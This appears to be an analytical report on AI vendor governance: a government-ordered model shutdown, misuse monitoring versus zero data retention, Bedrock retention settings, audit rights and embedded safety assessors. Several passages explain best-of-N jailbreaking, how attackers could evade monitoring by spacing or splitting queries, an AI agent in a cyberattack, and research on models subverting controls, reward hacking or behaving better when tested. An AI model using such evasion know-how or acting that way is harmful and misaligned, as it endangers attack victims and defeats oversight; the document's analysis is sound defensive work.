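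A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. This criticism has some merit, since Anthropic produced a better classifier in under three weeks, but it does not show that a worldwide shutdown was necessary. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the more specific evidence, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

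The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's export bureau advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer but never the weights. The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a rival model, though the essay doubts that this makes access an export. The head of the export bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

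Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order set aside. A claim against Anthropic would have been difficult because its standard terms let it suspend, without liability, a service that it reasonably believes the law prohibits. Customers therefore bore the consequences of a decision that began with a cloud host's complaint and ended with a government order, and they could not have prevented either by following the rules.

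### How fast should a vendor act?

The case for suspending an account quickly is strongest when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse. A criminal who gets working attack code from a model may use it within minutes, so a vendor that waits a week for an explanation may be too late. The victims will often be people who never agreed to take the risk. The vendor can reverse a mistaken suspension, unlike the theft of a database.

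A mistaken suspension can also do serious harm. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 300 referrals a day by urgency. A criminal steals one employee's login and uses it to write malicious software, and the vendor suspends the whole account for two days. This stops a real crime, but 600 patients' referrals must wait or go to staff who may have other work. A bank that uses a model to check suspicious payments might have to delay them or let some through unchecked. The vendor does not pay for these losses, so it has less reason to avoid them, although it would lose fees and perhaps the customer.

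Microsoft puts much of this risk on the customer through its high-risk clause, which requires products to stay reasonably safe if the service fails. That is fair to ask of a hospital, which needs plans for power cuts anyway. But the plan must suit the kind of cut-off. A customer who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to Opus 4.8, while one whose whole Anthropic account is suspended would need another company's model or enough trained staff to do the work. The insurer should test its assistant on a second vendor's model before it needs one.

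Vendors could reduce the harm by making cut-offs narrower. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions in the Israeli case, and Anthropic's terms let it suspend part of a service rather than all of it. A hospital or insurer could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to block the offending user first where that is safe, give its reasons in writing, and have a person review the decision within a day. The vendor could still act immediately against a serious threat.

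After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might prevent another shutdown over a minor flaw, but the draft doesn't include a measure of what a hospital or bank would lose if the model were withdrawn.

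## How can a vendor detect misuse without reading customers' data?

A vendor has to detect misuse before it can block a user or suspend an account. Microsoft found this difficult in the Israeli case because it had promised not to open customers' content. Companies that sell access to AI models face a similar conflict over prompts. Some misuse monitoring, the automated or human review of traffic to find prohibited or dangerous use, works only if someone keeps the traffic for days or weeks. But many banks, hospitals and law firms insist on zero data retention, which leaves the vendor nothing to analyse later. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to resolve the conflict by leaving the records with the customer.

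### Checking one request or many

The simplest form of monitoring is a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking prompts and answers in real time. The vendor can discard the text immediately afterwards, so this is compatible with zero data retention. But the classifier checks each request separately, which attackers can exploit.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security employee might have good reasons to ask any of these questions, but together they could point to a cyberattack.

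Attackers can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as submitting the same request in hundreds of small variations until one gets past the safeguards. If a filter has an independent 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each variation, an attacker who sends 400 has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^400). A test of single requests would therefore overstate how well the filter protects against this attack.

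Software that analyses stored traffic can compare requests made days apart or from different accounts. This may expose an attack before the attacker has finished, though it can't undo a harmful answer the model has already given. It can also help detect stolen logins, because a thief's requests may each look ordinary but still differ from what the account's owner normally asks.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organisations, delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions. The same kind of monitoring might catch an agent that exceeds its user's instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

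A vendor could detect some misuse without storing any text. If it kept only a count of blocked requests for each account, the 400 variations would stand out. A count would not help with Houze's example, though, because neither conversation contains anything the filter would block.

The argument for keeping the text is therefore sound in principle, but the public evidence for it is mostly examples. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their new systems, neither said how many attacks it had found in stored traffic that real-time filters had missed.

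### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some storage was already normal for ordinary business customers. OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts and answers. The dispute concerned customers who had arranged for zero retention or had chosen a cloud service that offered it.

Bedrock was popular with such customers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, prompts for every earlier model had stayed inside AWS's systems, and the models' developers never saw them. Bedrock passed many companies' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee.

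When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required 30-day storage of all prompts and answers on every platform, even for customers who had zero retention on its older models. By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open one after an automated system had flagged it. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

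On Bedrock, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. AWS warned at the bottom of its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The security researcher Chris Farris argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock was no longer a neutral party between companies and developers.

InfoQ collected more practical objections. Customers would have to add Anthropic to the list of companies that process their data and amend their contracts. An American hospital with a health privacy agreement with AWS might need another with Anthropic before it could send patient records. Farris also worried that American authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic, although AWS is an American company too. Because AWS introduced the sharing setting in the same minute as the model, security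 teams had no time to decide whether to block it.

One defence of the rule was that Anthropic wanted the data for safety, not training. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. This addresses a common fear, but it doesn't help a hospital that the law bars from sending records to another company for any purpose.

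The dispute paused when the government order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, but the rule returned with the model in July. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it would threaten the company's business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, OpenAI announced a system that would let it keep offering zero retention.

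### Bedrock's retention modes

AWS gives customers a setting, called a retention mode, that controls how much storage and review they permit. Each model has a minimum mode, and customers can use the model only if their setting is at least that permissive.

| Mode | What it permits | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| "none" | No storage by AWS and no sharing | Unavailable | Unavailable |
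| "default" | Whatever storage the model's own policy requires, but no sharing with the developer | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| "aws_review" | Storage by AWS, with possible review by AWS staff | Mode did not exist | Available |
| "provider_data_share" | In June, sharing with the developer; now the same treatment as "aws_review" | Available | Available |
| "inherit" | No choice at this level, so a broader setting applies | Depends on the broader setting | Depends on the broader setting |

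A customer can set a mode for its whole account and another for a project, which is a compartment within the account. AWS checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first setting that is not "inherit".

Suppose the insurer sets its account to "none" and leaves the project for its claims assistant on "inherit". AWS then applies the account's setting to the project. In June, Fable 5 could be used only with "provider_data_share", so Bedrock would have listed the model as unavailable and rejected the assistant's requests with an error message. For the insurer, that is much better than discovering later that AWS had stored policyholders' claims.

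The same request would still fail today. AWS now also accepts "aws_review" for Fable 5, but the insurer's "none" setting is more restrictive than that too. The insurer could switch only this project to "aws_review", which would make Fable 5 available there and leave its other projects at "none". AWS would still store nothing from an older model in the same project, because the setting allows storage but doesn't require it.

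A customer can get this wrong in several ways because Bedrock has two endpoints, the network addresses to which the customer's software sends requests. Only one endpoint has projects, so on the other the insurer would have to change the mode for its whole account. In July, Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* warned that the endpoints had separate settings, so a customer had to check both. The endpoints also record changes in different logs, and InfoQ pointed out that a security tool that monitors only the older log would miss a change in retention.

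The setting also applies to only one of AWS's geographical regions. An insurer that chose "none" in the United States and later opened a service in Germany would get each model's default there until it changed the setting. Under the default for most OpenAI models, AWS may store flagged traffic for up to 30 days. A large company can avoid most of these mistakes with an organisation-wide policy that allows employees to choose only "none".

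### When did prompts stop leaving AWS?

AWS's documents from June and November conflict on where Fable 5 prompts go, though both may have been right when AWS wrote them, because the arrangement changed during the summer. In June, AWS said that it shared the prompts with Anthropic, which kept them for up to 30 days. By November, it said that the prompts stayed within AWS, that AWS staff carried out any human review, and that sharing with developers was "not supported".

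The change probably came between early July and the end of August. Classmethod was still using "provider_data_share" to reach Fable 5 on 5 July. An early version of Anthropic's help page already stated that data from Bedrock stays in AWS. That version probably predates 31 August, when Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to its list of covered models, because it mentioned only Fable 5. On 1 September, Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* recorded an account switching from "provider_data_share" to "aws_review". AWS's launch announcement for Fable 5.1, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, confirmed that the model did not require sharing data with Anthropic.

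Prompts were still stored for 30 days and people could still review them, but the reviewers now worked for AWS. A Bedrock customer therefore no longer had to approve Anthropic as another company handling its data. The change did not help a bank that could not let any outsider read its records.

It is less clear whether Anthropic received prompts from Bedrock in June and July. Customers had to permit sharing, but the setting doesn't show whether any took place, and AWS now says only that it does not share content "today". An insurer that used Fable 5 in those months should assume that Anthropic may have received its prompts. If so, Anthropic should have deleted most of them by now under its 30-day limit.

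### Leaving the records with the customer

OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September after consulting more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributed the change to pressure from business customers.

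The two systems begin in much the same way. The customer sends a prompt, the model answers, and real-time filters check the exchange as before. The prompt and answer then go into storage that the customer controls, usually in its own cloud account. "Zero data retention" here means that the vendor keeps no copy, but the customer still has to keep a good deal of data. Software then reads the stored conversations and looks for patterns across them.

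The systems differ in what happens when the software detects suspected misuse. Anthropic's creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it, looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do. OpenAI's system also sends the customer a full alert, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that disagrees can appeal and choose whether to share the relevant conversations.

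| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the prompts sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud host on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Customer's own cloud storage | Storage that the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | Vendor, though eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer |
| What reads the prompts | Automated systems, then approved staff if something is flagged | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud host's on Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's automated systems |
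| Who receives the alert | Vendor | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who can act on it | Vendor | Customer; Anthropic keeps its general enforcement powers | Customer and OpenAI |
| Status in December 2026 | In force for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Public beta | Available to approved customers |

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's system reached public beta in late November. It works on Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers who store the records themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and each time the software reads them.

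OpenAI planned to begin rolling out the system and publish a technical white paper in September. It now lists the system among its retention options, with a setup guide, and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper. Customers still need OpenAI's approval to use the system.

### Who can still get zero retention?

Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models while it finished the new system. On AWS this lasts until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS says it will store all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. By then, a customer that can't accept storage by AWS will need to have the new safeguards working or return to an older model.

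Anthropic's *Covered Models* also limits the temporary offer to customers' "own internal business applications", a condition that an insurer could easily miss. A tool that helps the insurer's employees summarise claims would qualify, but a chatbot for policyholders probably would not. Anthropic has agreed separate terms that let some companies with products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers.

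Both vendors attach conditions to zero retention. Anthropic can change or withdraw its temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies. It then stores the conversations in encrypted form and keeps them from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can also store flagged conversations and let staff read them. Whatever the customer's settings, it keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

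These exceptions are reasonable, since a vendor that could never look at customers' data could do little to stop a determined criminal. But the insurer should not promise policyholders that nobody outside the company will ever read their claims.

### What the customer's keys protect

If a customer holds the encryption key to its stored conversations, the vendor's employees and anyone who steals the files cannot read them. The monitoring software still has to read the text to analyse it, so the customer must trust that the software passes on only what the vendor has described.

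Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, described the arrangement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud host operates the detection instead. Pogorelec reports that all the data then stays in the host's environment, where neither the host's staff nor Anthropic's can review it. For Bedrock customers, this is stricter than the summer's change, which still let AWS staff read flagged conversations.

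Customers take on a new risk. A law firm that previously didn't keep its prompts now has a store of confidential conversations to protect. The insurer's risk would change less, because it probably already keeps its assistant's transcripts to deal with complaints.

### What the monitoring can miss

Anthropic's software checks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen logins. The insurer still has to find other problems itself, such as a policyholder who invents storm damage or an assistant that gives wrong advice about flood cover.

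An attacker may also be able to avoid detection by spacing out suspicious questions. The software analyses a "rolling window" of recent traffic, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the window's length. Anthropic argues that it needs data for a meaningful period but does not explain why that period should be 30 days. If the window were 30 days, someone who asked one suspicious question every five weeks would never have two in it at once. Most attackers would find that too slow, and Anthropic has a good reason to keep the length secret, since disclosing it would show attackers how long to wait.

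Attacks that involve several customers may be harder to detect. If a criminal stole logins from the insurer, a bank and a shipping company, and used each for a third of the work, each company's records would contain only part of the pattern. Both vendors emphasise the value of comparing accounts, but neither said in its announcement whether its software can compare different customers' records. On Bedrock, the records remain within AWS, so Anthropic cannot combine them with its direct customers' records.

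Neither vendor gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate in its announcement, so a customer should ask for both before deciding how many people to assign to the alerts. Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 200 claims a day and the software wrongly flags one in 200. The insurer would get about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If it also had one real attack a year and the software caught it, 365 of 366 alerts would be false. Employees who had dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts might well dismiss the real one. With one false alarm in 20,000 claims, there would be fewer than four a year, and the insurer could investigate each properly.

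### What if the customer ignores an alert?

Suppose a criminal steals the login of one of the insurer's programmers and spends three weeks using Claude to prepare an attack on a hospital. Under Anthropic's system, the software connects the requests and sends the insurer a Safety Case. An analyst there reads the conversations, asks the programmer about them and cancels the login. The system works well here because the insurer is also a victim and can quickly find out whether the programmer wrote the prompts, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have had to guess.

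Another good reason to leave the review to customers, according to Anthropic, is that many hold legal, financial or medical information that only certain people may see, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

The insurer would lose little by responding slowly to an alert. If nobody opened one for a week because of a holiday, the hospital would suffer most of the harm. When Anthropic announced the system, it set no deadline for answering alerts and no penalty for ignoring them. It also did not say whether its own staff would know that an alert existed. Its usage policy and real-time filters still apply, and its contract lets it suspend a customer. But if Anthropic never learned of the alert, it might not act until a filter caught something or the hospital complained.

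Bedrock customers have a somewhat stronger reason to respond. If AWS's abuse detection finds a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask for an explanation and can suspend customers who do not reply. But AWS wrote that rule before the new safeguards entered beta, and it did not say whether an unanswered Safety Case would lead to such an email.

The problem is worse if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. If the Israeli military unit had used a system like Anthropic's, any alert about its surveillance would have gone to the unit itself. Anthropic reduces this risk by restricting the system to eligible organisations, and a large bank with its own compliance department is a fairly safe choice. Even so, a manager who approved the misuse may be able to close the alert.

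OpenAI's design deals better with a customer who ignores alerts, since OpenAI learns the category and severity and can restrict the account itself. But it may make mistaken suspensions more likely. A report of severe cyber misuse could describe a thief or the insurer's own security team testing its defences, and OpenAI cannot read the conversations to find out which. The insurer could share them to prove its innocence, but they might contain the information it wanted to keep private.

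Anthropic could reduce the danger of ignored alerts without seeing any prompts. It could require customers to resolve serious alerts within, say, 24 hours, and have the software report only whether they did. If the insurer missed the deadline, Anthropic could suspend the login involved and leave the rest of the account working. A careless or dishonest customer could still mark every alert as resolved without reading it, so an independent reviewer would need to check a sample.

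## What may each side audit?

An audit right lets one company check another's work rather than rely on its assurances. Customers have some rights to inspect vendors, mainly to check how they protect data. Vendors can demand to know who their customers are and how those customers use a model. Independent assessors have recently begun examining the models themselves inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the developers invite them, and customers have no say in what they test.

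### What customers may inspect

Most of a customer's audit rights come from its data-processing agreement, the part of the contract that governs how a vendor handles personal data. EU data protection law requires these agreements to allow audits. The large vendors comply, but they prefer to give customers existing reports instead.

Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers receive the company's outside auditors' reports on request. They may also conduct their own audit, normally no more than once in 12 months, after agreeing on the date and scope with Anthropic. OpenAI (2025) permits a yearly audit only as far as data protection law requires, and may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law allows. Microsoft (2025) accepts a further audit only if its existing reports cannot reasonably meet the customer's legal needs.

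AWS (2025) goes furthest in replacing the customer's audit with its own. Under its agreement for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run by staff in the EU, a customer exercises its audit right by instructing AWS to carry out the audit that AWS already commissions every year. The customer can ask for something different, and if AWS declines, the customer may end the contract. Leaving would be expensive for an insurer that has built its assistant on Bedrock. A 2021 copy of AWS's standard agreement has almost the same clause.

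Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* lets customers review Google's security documents. Earlier versions also let customers send their own auditors for a fee, but a customer should check the current wording.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS (European Sovereign Cloud) | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Audit reports; summary of the latest penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) | Privacy and security policies; possibly a summary of audit reports | Security certificates and audit reports | Audit reports, with any material findings | Security documents |
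| Who carries out the customer's audit | Customer or its auditor | Customer or its auditor | AWS's auditor, unless AWS agrees otherwise | Independent accredited firm | Check current addendum |
| How often | Once in 12 months, or more if there are signs of non-compliance or a data regulator requires it | Once a year | At least once a year | By agreement | Check current addendum |
| Who pays | Customer, usually including Anthropic's costs | Customer | AWS | Customer, including Microsoft's time | Check current addendum |
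| What happens to the results | Customer may use them only for regulatory audits or to confirm compliance | Confidential to OpenAI | Confidential to AWS | Customer must share serious findings, and Microsoft must fix them | Check current addendum |

Cost alone will deter many customers from auditing. If an audit firm charged the insurer $50,000 and Microsoft billed another $10,000 for its employees' time, the audit would cost a quarter of the $240,000 the insurer spends on its model each year.

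The larger limitation is on what the customer may audit. Anthropic's agreement lets a customer examine the controls that protect its data and Anthropic's compliance with the agreement. The insurer could find out whether too many Anthropic employees can open its policyholders' claims, but it could not demand the records of Anthropic's safety tests or investigate why the model misreads accounts written in broken English. An insurer that runs a Llama model on Bedrock has even less access to the developer, because its data agreement is with AWS and Meta processes none of its data.

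National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that customers also ask for the right to attack the system in tests, agreed standards that it must meet before launch, and notice of model updates and safety incidents. It suggests that a vendor's inability to explain how its system reaches its answers may be a warning sign. That test is hard to apply to language models because even their developers can explain only part of how they work, so a customer would learn more from the vendor's test results.

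### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 test

Vendors most often offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, and for a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

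Suppose a vendor requires a manager to approve every change to its live systems. The auditor might pick 25 changes and check that each was approved. If they all were, the control worked, even if one of the changes introduced a model that gives worse advice about flood damage.

According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's SOC 2 Type 2 examination covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Including that category might help detect a service that drops half of a long document, but it wouldn't establish that the model interprets the document correctly.

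SOC 2 reports also cover only a past period. AWS issues one every six months, about six weeks after the end of the 12 months it covers. Just before a new report appears, the latest audit evidence is therefore about seven and a half months old. AWS also publishes letters to cover the gap, but a vendor's letter is weaker evidence than an auditor's tests.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and corrects the problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. OpenAI's management system under this standard covers its models as well as its products, so it is more relevant to the insurer's concerns than SOC 2 is.

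But the company largely sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. The standard does not specify how often a model may give dangerous advice. A developer could follow a careful, certified process, accept a 2 per cent error rate and release a model that the insurer would consider unsafe. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for considering such risks, and a vendor without one should be able to explain how it considers them.

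### Stronger rights for EU financial firms

An insurer in the EU can require more of its vendor than most customers can, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets minimum terms for contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers. Under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, and require the supplier to help during incidents and cooperate with financial regulators.

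Article 30 of the Act adds stricter terms if the service supports a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances or its ability to operate. The firm, its chosen auditor and its regulator must have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy important documents on site. The supplier cannot use other contract terms to obstruct these rights. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service, and take part in realistic tests of the firm's defences. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

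The insurer has to decide whether its assistant supports a critical function. An assistant that decides and pays thousands of claims probably does, but one that only tells policyholders which documents to send might not, since employees could answer the same questions during an outage.

The vendors' ordinary data agreements do not meet these stricter terms. OpenAI permits audits only to the extent that data protection law requires, and DORA is not a data protection law. Anthropic allows a second audit within 12 months if a data protection regulator demands one, but the exception does not mention financial regulators. AWS's clause lets customers carry out their own inspections only if AWS agrees.

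Vendors therefore need to add separate terms for financial customers. AWS, Microsoft and Google offer these as addenda. An insurer that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI should get equivalent terms in writing before launch, because it remains responsible to its regulator if the contract is inadequate.

Banks and other firms with unrestricted audit rights can share the cost of a joint audit or use the vendor's certificates and reports instead of sending their own inspectors to every data centre. For critical functions, however, EU rules do not let them rely solely on these documents over time. In November 2025, European regulators put AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft on their first list of critical suppliers, which lets the regulators inspect these companies directly. The list did not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

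DORA is mainly about keeping services secure and running. An auditor could use it to ask how a vendor approves a model update or recovers from a failed one, but the Act sets no standard for the quality of a model's advice.

### What vendors may demand from customers

The terms that let vendors check on customers are shorter than those that let customers check on vendors and, in some respects, broader. Anthropic can make reasonable requests for information to support compliance with its usage policy. AWS can request information or materials related to a customer's content, including copies of software that runs on users' own devices. If AWS reasonably believes a customer's content caused a fault, the customer must also help trace it.

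These clauses set no annual limit and do not require the vendor to agree on the scope beforehand or pay the customer's costs. But neither gives the vendor a right to enter the customer's offices or search its computers. The vendor must make a reasonable request.

If Anthropic asked who reviews the assistant's coverage decisions, the insurer should answer and provide examples. If Anthropic asked for every claim file from the past year, the insurer would have good reason to object, because the files contain policyholders' medical and financial details. It could offer a small sample with the names removed. It could probably also withhold its lawyers' advice. A general objection based on trade secrets would be weaker, because Anthropic must keep confidential anything the insurer marks as confidential.

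Refusing a vendor's request could still lead to suspension. Section D.2 of Anthropic's commercial terms requires customers to cooperate and to follow the usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is using the service in violation of that section. The insurer could dispute whether the request was reasonable, but it might lose the service in the meantime. AWS gives customers two business days to remove content that it reasonably believes is prohibited, and can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services. A customer should therefore decide in advance who will answer such requests and which records that person may release.

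### Assessors inside the developers

Customers cannot inspect a developer's safety work, but a few outside organisations now can. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of sensitive material. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

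Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Assessors can examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other assessors, which include SecureBio and Accenture.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

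Of the two assignments described in most detail, Apollo Research's is the broader. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can judge how much weight to give its conclusions.

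Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce will consider how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

This kind of access matters because tests of a finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could cause harm inside the company long before the model is released. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

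Critics think OpenAI has offered too little. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the pilot as a voluntary programme, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. This criticism seems fair, because a fixed scope makes it harder for an assessor to follow unexpected evidence. Access alone isn't enough. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face emphasised that assessors also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

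### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 reviews of Anthropic show the value and limits of outside scrutiny. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

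They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public report would therefore have gotten too favourable an impression.

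This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report and arranged before METR's staff moved in. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Their willingness to publish such criticism is some evidence of independence, although a right to block publication could still discourage an assessor from making harsher criticisms.

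For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. This compromise is useful because readers at least learn when important evidence is missing.

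| Assessment | What the assessors could use | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could block or redact it; did neither |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions |
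| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope for four months | Redactions and delays; Apollo may explain its limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site review of alignment tests for six weeks | Redactions and delays |

Little of this work covers the advice a policyholder receives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on what a misaligned model might do inside Anthropic, and argues that customers' use of the model is less likely to lead to catastrophe. The insurer could read every assessment without learning whether Claude understands the insurer's flood policy.

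### Can a customer rely on the findings?

A customer can use a published assessment to choose a model, but will rarely have a legal claim if the assessment proves wrong. The insurer has no contract with METR, and courts are reluctant to hold the author of a general report liable to every reader. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), for example, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditor owed no duty to investors who relied on the company's published accounts when deciding whether to buy shares. An insurer that relied on a study of catastrophic risk to approve a claims assistant would have an even weaker case.

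The insurer would not have much of a claim against the developer either. Anthropic's terms disclaim every warranty they do not expressly give, and they do not warrant METR's conclusions. A customer might have a claim if it could prove that the developer knowingly misdescribed an assessment to win the sale.

Security audits can have more legal effect because some contracts refer to them. Microsoft promises to fix problems identified in its audit reports promptly and to the auditor's satisfaction. A customer could ask for a similar promise about safety assessments. For example, the vendor might agree to tell the insurer within five days if an assessor found a serious fault in the version the insurer uses, and to explain how it would respond. This would be more useful to the insurer than a right to sue METR, which might become much more cautious in its work if every reader could claim damages.

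### What the insurer can check before launch

If the insurer buys Claude directly from Anthropic, it can test the assistant thoroughly but can verify little about how Anthropic made the model.

| Question | What the insurer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the advice accurate? | Answers to its own test claims | Answers to questions it did not think to ask |
| Does the model refuse to help with fraud? | Responses to dishonest requests | Results of Anthropic's unpublished safety tests |
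| Which model is running? | The version name in its software | That the vendor has changed nothing else that affects the answers |
| Is the data secure? | Audit reports, a penetration test summary and possibly its own audit | Everything since the last audit |
| Where did the model learn its behaviour? | Published documents | Most details of the training data and methods |
| Does Anthropic monitor its models well? | METR's published reviews | The evidence that Anthropic redacted or did not supply |

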